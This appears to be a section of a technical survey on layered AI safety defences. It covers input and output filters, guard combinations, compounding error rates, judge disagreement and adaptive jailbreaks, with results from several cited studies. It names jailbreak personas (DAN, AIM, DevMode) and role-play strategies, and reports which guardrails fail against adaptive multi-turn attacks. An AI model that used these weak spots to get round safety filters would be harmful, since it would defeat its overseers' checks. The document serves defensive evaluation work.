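An output check doesn't have to end in a refusal. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Agentic Moderation*, propose a system for models that read text and images in which several AI agents, each with its own task, try to replace a harmful answer with a safe one:

- the Shield classifies the text and image under 45 policy categories, then tells the model to refuse, answer in a safer way or proceed normally;
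- the Responder writes the answer;
- the Evaluator judges whether the answer is harmful, a refusal or off the point;
- the Reflector explains what is wrong with a harmful answer so that the Responder can write a new one.

For a fiction service, this could mean removing dangerous instructions from a scene without ending the story. The method reportedly reduced attack success by 7% to 19%, but the results for individual models are more mixed. The table shows answers first without the added agents, then with both the Shield and the Reflector.

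| Model | Harmful answers | Answers that missed the point | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% → 53% | 17% → 17% | 15% → 30% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 71% → 63% | 9% → 9% | 20% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% → 63% | 12% → 5% | 25% → 33% |
| LLaMA 3.2 Vision (11B) | 6% → 23% | 73% → 39% | 21% → 38% |

The system helped the two LLaVA models, which had no specific safety training. It made no difference to Qwen's rate of harmful answers and almost quadrupled LLaMA's. LLaMA had originally seemed safe largely because most of its answers were irrelevant or nonsensical. With more guidance, it followed more requests, including harmful ones. The breakdown by attack type can't be used to determine where the method works best, because some of its rows add up to well over 100%.

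The Shield added about 0.015 seconds per request and the Reflector about 1.5 seconds, while generating an answer took 9.5 seconds on average. The delay is modest for these slow models, but 1.5 seconds would be noticeable in a spoken conversation. On a test of ordinary image questions, the full system lowered LLaMA's score from 74% to 68%, while the other models' scores changed by two points at most.

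### Output checks on image and video generators

An image generator can produce a violent or sexual picture from a prompt that seems harmless, so checking the finished picture is especially useful. For video, OpenAI runs Sora 2's output frames and written scene descriptions through safety models.

OpenAI's September 2026 *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* contains results for a deployed system with checks before and after generation. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The table covers Sunburst, one of the product's two models. The last column is the blocked share divided by the total of blocked and shown.

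| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Share of unsafe cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

The filters caught about 95% of unsafe cases. The 1.09% rate is lower than the share they missed because the system generated a safe image for most of the prompts. The filters did worst on wrongdoing, perhaps because a picture of a document or a tool may be harmful only if someone uses it in a certain way. The results combine all the blocks, so they don't show how much the check on the finished image contributed.

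The other model, Flare, showed unsafe images for 1.41% of the prompts, compared with 1.64% for the previous version of the product. Neither new model's improvement on this measure was statistically significant. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless requests the system blocked or how it handled role-play.

The test prompts were also fixed in advance, whereas people can keep rewording a request until it works. *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (The News International, June 2026) relayed a BBC report that a British security startup had obtained such images from ChatGPT by slightly changing its prompts.

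Even a low failure rate can produce many unsafe images on a large service. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one request in 10,000 resembled the test prompts and the newer model failed as often as Sunburst, users would receive about 4,400 unsafe images a week.

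## How layered defences across modalities are evaluated

One layer's score may not show how often attacks on the whole system succeed. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) gives an example from AI agents that plan a robot's actions. The RoboGuard guardrail failed to stop 82.05% of jailbreak attacks at its first check, but only 23.85% of the attacks led to a physical hazard, apparently because RoboGuard also makes the agent revise its plan.

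### Multiplying the error rates

Suppose an input filter passes 10% of attacks, the model complies with 60% of those, and an output filter misses 20% of the harmful answers. Then 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.20, or 1.2%, of the attacks succeed. In general,

$$\text{attack success rate} = P(\text{pass}) \times P(\text{comply} \mid \text{pass}) \times P(\text{miss} \mid \text{pass and comply})$$

The second and third rates must be measured on attacks that got past the earlier layers. If the developer measured the output filter's 20% miss rate on a general collection of harmful answers, it may be too low here, because the attacks that reach this filter have already got past another one, perhaps with a disguise that works on both. If the output filter misses 60% of them, 3.6% of all attacks succeed instead of 1.2%.

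A fairly weak link between the two filters' mistakes is enough to cause this. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a standard formula for the share of attacks that two layers both miss:

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad \text{where } s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares that each layer misses, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated. With $p_1 = 0.10$ and $p_2 = 0.20$, the first term is 2%, and $s_1 s_2$ is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. A correlation of one third therefore raises the share that both miss from 2% to 6%. If the model complies with 60% of what both layers miss, the success rate is 3.6%.

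### How much extra layers help

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences alone and in combination, measuring how much each reduced the success of five attacks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of successful attacks that remained. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

| Combination | Left by the first alone | Left by the second alone | Left by both if independent | Left by both, measured |
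|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard and WildGuard, checking the prompt | 46.0% | 20.1% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard, checking the answer | 33.0% | 29.2% | 9.6% | 16.3% |
| A pair of input guards, then a pair of output guards | 17.7% | 16.3% | 2.9% | 5.4% |

Each combination let through 1.4 to 1.9 times as many successful attacks as it would have if the layers' mistakes were independent. This is only a rough test, because the figures are averages over five very different attacks. The extra layers were still worthwhile, since using both pairs of guards let through about a third as many successful attacks as either pair alone. The extra layers added 0.48 seconds to the average response. Adding a third output guard and a safety reminder in the prompt cut the attack success rate from 5.4% to 2.6%, but raised the delay to 2.16 seconds.

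None of the five attacks used a fixed persona. Luo and Han had tried three well-known ones, AIM, DevMode and DAN, which worked on 95% to 100% of harmful goals with Vicuna. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 they worked on at most 1%, less often than the same requests without a persona (7% and 5%), probably because newer models' training covers these personas. The team therefore dropped them from the later tests, so the results for combined layers don't help much in predicting what would happen with an unfamiliar character. Chowdhury and colleagues' frames, which were not copies of these prompts, removed most refusals from several open models.

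Alotaibi and Ahmed built a larger stack of seven defences around Vicuna-7B, including a guard model, two linear probes and a filter for unlikely strings of words. Their main attack succeeded 74% of the time without any defence. It succeeded 3% of the time with the guard model alone and 2.3% with all seven layers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With the other six layers but no guard model, it succeeded 57% of the time.

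The team also tried to predict the 57% figure from tests of single layers. They counted an attack as likely to succeed on a harmful request only if separate attacks had beaten all six layers on that request, which gave 47%. This method also gave predictions that were too low for all four pairs of layers they tested. One probable reason is that each separate attack sometimes fails by chance, which makes the overlap in the layers' weaknesses look smaller than it is.

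Alotaibi and Ahmed found that much of the correlation between layers' failures came from the requests themselves, because some were easier to get answered whichever defence was in place. Differences in difficulty accounted for 71% of the association between layers on Vicuna (leaving out the guard model) and 34% on Llama 2. The study found little evidence that layers failed together because they worked in similar ways. No pair of layers clearly failed together more often than two runs of the same attack on the undefended model did. Choosing filters that look different therefore doesn't guarantee that they will fail on different requests.

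### Repeated attempts and small samples

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 1.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.012)^{100} \approx 70\%$$

At 3.6% per attempt, it is about 97%.

Real attempts may not be independent, especially if the attacker keeps sending the same request. Luo and Han repeated 100 plain harmful requests and counted a request as successful if any attempt worked.

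| Attempts per request | Vicuna | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 7% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 7% | 5% |
| 36 | 94% | 8% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 11% | 9% |

The success rate for requests to GPT-4o rose from 7% after five attempts to only 11% after 80. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, the rate would have reached about 69%, so a few requests must have been much easier than the rest. Someone who rewords a request each time may succeed more often, which is one reason to test with varied wording.

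The table also shows why a success rate should be reported with the number of attempts. Suppose testers make ten attempts at each of ten requests and succeed ten times in total. The success rate per attempt is 10%, but the share of requests with at least one success could be anywhere from 10%, if all the successes were on one request, to 100%, if there was one on each. To make comparisons fair, Luo and Han gave all attacks of the same type the same number of attempts.

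A test with no successes doesn't establish that the rate is zero. The highest rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with no successes in 300 independent trials is the solution of

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

which is about 1%. A system with that failure rate would have a 5% chance of getting through the whole test without a failure. Luo and Han's strictest combination stopped every successful attack on GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, in a test with 200 harmful goals. For any one of the five attacks, no successes on 200 goals is still compatible with a rate of about 1.5%.

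### The same filters in front of two models

Wang and colleagues tested 13 versions of nine guardrails, placing each one alone in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B, which has had less safety training. They counted a jailbreak as successful if the guardrail allowed the text it checked (the prompt or the answer, depending on the version) and the judge found that the answer met the harmful goal.

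They grouped their measures under three headings. Security covers the attack success rate and the pass rate, efficiency covers the added delay and memory use, and utility covers the false positive rate. The attacks came from four collections:

- 1,000 jailbreak prompts from the internet;
- 100 harmful instructions, which they used to run six kinds of attack;
- 315 harmful prompts in Bengali;
- 600 prompts for attacks that unfold over several messages.

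Another 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic measured false positives.

Both models received the same 1,000 prompts from the internet, so an input filter's pass rate was the same for both, but the success rates were very different.

| Guardrail | Pass rate | Success, Llama-3-8B | Success, Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8% | 47.4% |
| Llama Guard, input | 56.3% | 6.2% | 19.4% |
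| Llama Guard, output | – | 6.1% | 25.0% |
| WildGuard, input | 3.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| WildGuard, output | – | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| GuardReasoner, input | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner, output | – | 2.3% | 5.0% |

Llama Guard's input check prevented 28 successful jailbreaks per 100 prompts on Vicuna but fewer than two on Llama 3. Multiplying the share of prompts that pass the filter by the success rate without a filter gives an expected success rate of 26.7% for Vicuna and 4.4% for Llama 3. The actual rate was lower on Vicuna and higher on Llama 3, so the filter caught a larger share of the prompts that worked on Vicuna than of all prompts, and a smaller share of those that worked on Llama 3. A developer therefore can't calculate the combined system's jailbreak success rate from separate tests of the filter and the model.

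The dashes are there because the pass rate that Wang and colleagues list for output filters counts only harmful answers that got through, so it equals the attack success rate. An output filter behind a model that refuses everything would have a pass rate of zero without catching anything. This is why GuardReasoner's output version had the best average pass rate in the study (14.1% on Llama 3, against 28.0% for the input version), although slightly more attacks succeeded with it.

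To rank the guardrails, the team converted five measures to a common scale and averaged them. PromptGuard came first because it is small and fast, although it let through about 60% of attacks on average. GuardReasoner's input version allowed the fewest successful attacks but came last, mainly because of its delay and memory use. The ranking gives saving memory as much weight as preventing harm, so an operator with other priorities would need to weight the measures differently.

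### Matched prompts with and without images

To learn whether images weaken a system, testers need to send it the same request with and without an image. Twenty-six professional red teamers wrote 726 harmful prompts for a two-phase test of commercial models, published in February 2026. Half the prompts combined text with an image, and each of these had a text-only equivalent. The researchers sent the full set to four models and later to those models' successors. Annotators who didn't know which model had written an answer rated its harmfulness from 1 to 5, giving 82,256 ratings in all.

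| Model | Success, text and image | Success, text only | Ratings of "very" or "extremely" harmful | Stock refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 30% | 9.4% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 26% | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 12% | 3.2% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 63% | 37.6% | 2.1% |
| Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% | 29.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 47% | 31% | 20.5% | 31.1% |
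| Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% | 18.2% | 40.0% |

Among the newer models, adding an image made almost no difference to the success rates for GPT-5 (27.4% with an image and 26.2% without), Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Qwen Omni. Pixtral Large was more vulnerable to text alone. The rates for the four older models are less certain because the researchers published two conflicting sets of figures. For GPT-4o with text alone, one set gives 4.3% and the other 30%. The table uses the second set, which fits the published ratings.

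GPT-5 had a higher attack success rate than GPT-4o, but the success rates match the share of ratings above 1, so they seem to include only mildly harmful answers. Ratings of "very" or "extremely" harmful fell from 9.4% for GPT-4o to 5.5% for GPT-5, so which model looks safer depends on the cut-off. The two phases used different numbers of annotators, so some of the change may be due to who did the rating.

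Refusals also complicate the comparison because a stock refusal gets the lowest harm rating. A model that refused everything would look perfectly safe, and the researchers included no harmless prompts to expose the problem. They attribute Claude's low scores to frequent refusals, but they counted few stock refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Annotators may have recorded refusals with explanations as ordinary harmless answers.

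The researchers tested the models through the companies' public interfaces, so they couldn't tell which layer had produced a refusal. GPT-4o's stock refusals might have come from the model's training, an input filter or a check on the answer. Such refusals nearly disappeared in GPT-5, which could mean that OpenAI changed any of these. Tests of this kind can compare whole systems but can't isolate the effect of a single layer.

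Role-play was the most common strategy, used in 254 of the 726 prompts. A statistical model estimated its chance of success at 32%, compared with 7% to 22% for the other five named strategies. The model had not fully converged, and the red teamers chose which strategy to use for each request, so role-play's advantage is uncertain. A direct test would send each request both with and without the persona.

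Even carefully matched pairs can differ in more than the image. In one pair, the image version refers to a person in a photograph, while the text version names a singer. A model that declines to identify people from photographs might refuse the image version for that reason alone.

*MMJailBench* (2026) compares requests accompanied by relevant images, control images and no image. Relevant images mattered much more for some models, such as Step3-VL-10B, than for others, such as Gemma3-12B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was relatively more vulnerable with no image. Without control images, testers can't tell whether a model is responding to an image's content or just its presence.

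Defences also need testing on each route. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) found that ECSO, the captioning defence that Ma and colleagues also tried, cut the success rate of two image attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B to about 10% but was ineffective against attacks that relied mainly on text. An evaluation that used only the image attacks would have made ECSO look like a good general defence.

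### Switching off one layer at a time

Running the same attacks with and without a layer is the most direct way to find out what it contributes. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for prompt injection, a related attack that gives a system unauthorized instructions. None of 5,000 attacks leaked information with every defence on, but 23 did without the output filter.

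But the output filter also stopped every leak when it was the only defence. The other layers would still matter if that filter failed, because they kept the leak rate down to 0.5% without it. Switching off one of them while the filter was working would not show this, since the leak rate would stay the same. It therefore helps to test each layer alone as well as to remove it from the full system.

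An average attack success rate can also hide cases where adding a layer makes a defence less effective. *DefenSee* (2025), a defence for models that read images, analyses a picture in three ways, one of which extracts any readable text. The complete version had the lowest average, 1.79%, but versions with a part missing did better on some topics. These rates come from searching the answers for keywords, so small differences between versions may not be real.

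Few people outside a company can run such tests on its products, so most rely on what the company publishes. Anthropic breaks down the figures for its prototype classifiers by layer, but OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 doesn't give this breakdown.

### How the judge changes the result

Every attack success rate depends on a judge, and judges can disagree widely. *JailMeter* collected 330 answers from GPT-4o mini to jailbreak prompts, leaving out obvious refusals. People labelled an answer as a success only if it showed an understanding of the harmful question and answered it completely. The paper then tested eight existing judging methods and its own. The table shows some of these methods, with success rates calculated from the published error rates.

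| Judge | Attack success rate it would give | Labels that match the human ones |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 22% | – |
| Method based on Llama Guard | 0% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 8% | 80.9% |
| HarmBench prompt | 34% | 79.7% |
| PastTense | 42% | 69.4% |
| JailbreakRadar | 92% | 29.1% |
| JailMeter | 22% | 97.3% |

The same answers could therefore support a claim that the attacks never work or that they nearly always do. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this. The Llama Guard method was right 77.9% of the time even though it found none of the successful attacks, because 77.9% of the answers came from failed attacks.

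JailMeter tries to remove what its developers call jailbreak noise, meaning material that has nothing to do with the harmful question. In a role-play answer, this could include a character's greetings and boasts. One AI agent divides the answer into pieces and another picks out those that address the question. Two more score the selection for relevance, $s_{rel}$, and conciseness, $s_{con}$, which they combine as

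$$\text{quality} = s_{rel} - \beta(1 - s_{con})$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for unnecessary text. The system revises the selection until the quality stops improving, then a final agent judges only what is left. That final agent working alone on the full answer was right 87.9% of the time, so the selection process accounts for about nine points of JailMeter's accuracy.

The other judges' scores are probably somewhat unfair to them, because several were built to detect policy violations or harmful content rather than complete answers, and a partial answer can still be dangerous. JailMeter handles only text, and its developers warn that an attacker could write answers designed to mislead it.

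Alotaibi and Ahmed found further problems with a judge based on a general language model. When it graded the same answer twice, its verdict changed in 4.7% of cases. It also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second model classified 167 of those as harmful. Treating these refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by seven to nine percentage points for most of the defences. On a sample that included many of the hardest cases, the judge identified only 69% of the answers that a human annotator considered successful attacks.

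Judge errors of this size don't cast doubt on a drop from 74% to 3%, but they could easily account for a difference of a few points between two filters. The errors are harder to detect when the judge is also the filter, as Llama Guard was in Ma and colleagues' test, because the model overlooks the same answers in both roles.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

In a fixed test, every defence faces the same prompts. This makes comparisons fair and easy to repeat, but real attackers can change their approach after a refusal. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much this matters by comparing plain harmful requests, requests with one fixed string of characters added, and prompts rewritten specifically to get past each layer. The table shows the share of each type that three of the layers blocked on Vicuna-7B.

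| Layer | Plain requests | Fixed string added | Rewritten for that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for unlikely text | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Linear probe, middle layer | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |

Depending on which fixed test a developer chose, the text filter would look perfect or useless. The probe would look good in the first test, and its failure would be a surprise when someone adapted to it. (On Llama 2, it still blocked 49% of the rewritten prompts, so the result depends on the model as well.)

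An adaptive attack in which a language model rewrote its own prompts succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the earlier adaptive attack, and used a thirtieth of the computing effort. One adaptive test is therefore not enough, since a defence can resist one kind of attacker and fail against another.

Wang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. On Llama 3, GuardReasoner's input check reduced the success rate of the fixed internet prompts to zero. Two adaptive attacks that use a single message, TAP and LLM-Fuzzer, succeeded only 3% and 1% of the time. But X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and revise a whole conversation, succeeded 92% of the time. A fixed set of multi-message attacks succeeded 14% of the time, so neither adaptation nor extra messages alone fully explains the failure. The guard seems unable to handle the two combined, although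 X-Teaming was also much stronger than the fixed set when there was no guard.

These findings limit how much protection can be expected from Luo and Han's combinations. Luo and Han chose their five attacks by testing models without defences, and acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. They also tested only single messages. In adaptive tests with human attackers, it is also useful to measure how long it takes to break a defence. For example, one attacker needed 100 hours to fully break Anthropic's exchange classifier.

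### Harmless role-play as a control

Every added layer can wrongly block harmless prompts. If an input filter and an output filter each wrongly flag a share $b$ of harmless exchanges, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag a share of $2b - b^2$, as *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (2024) points out. For $b = 1\%$, this is 1.99%. Adding an input filter to the paper's own output filter would have helped little, because only four of 520 harmful requests produced answers that looked harmless on their own.

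Layered defences can block more harmless prompts than this formula suggests. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, 26 of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered with the guard model alone, including 8 that Vicuna refused without any defence. With all seven layers, 83 went unanswered. The full stack refused 23 prompts that no single layer had refused, probably because some layers changed the prompt or the instructions before others acted. It also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from a second set designed to resemble harmful ones. The six extra layers had almost no measurable benefit against the main attack, so they were not nearly worth the added refusals.

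Luo and Han's recommended combinations did much better, but their results show how the choice of harmless prompts can hide a problem. On GPT-5.4-mini, the strictest combination slightly improved the model's score on ordinary instructions, yet it wrongly rejected 7.6% of 250 safe prompts from XSTest. The model without defences rejected none. Luo and Han call the rejected prompts extreme borderline cases, such as questions about fictional characters' credit card details, but these may be fairly ordinary for a fiction service. The lighter combination of PromptGuard and WildGuard rejected only 1.2%, though it also stopped fewer attacks.

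A better control would put harmful and harmless requests into the same persona frames, as Chowdhury and colleagues did when they studied models without filters. Each request would also appear without a frame, giving four versions of every test:

| | No persona frame | Persona frame |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Does the system stop plain harm? | Does the frame help the attack? |
| Harmless request | Does the topic cause false alarms? | Does the frame cause false alarms? |

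Testers could run harmful and harmless requests, each with and without role-play framing, in text, image and speech, with each layer on and off. If a filter blocks harmful and harmless role-play requests equally often, it is detecting role-play rather than harm.

The harmless role-play set also needs to be large. A defence that raises no false alarms in 300 messages may still have a false-alarm rate of 1% per message, which could interrupt about a quarter of 30-message stories.
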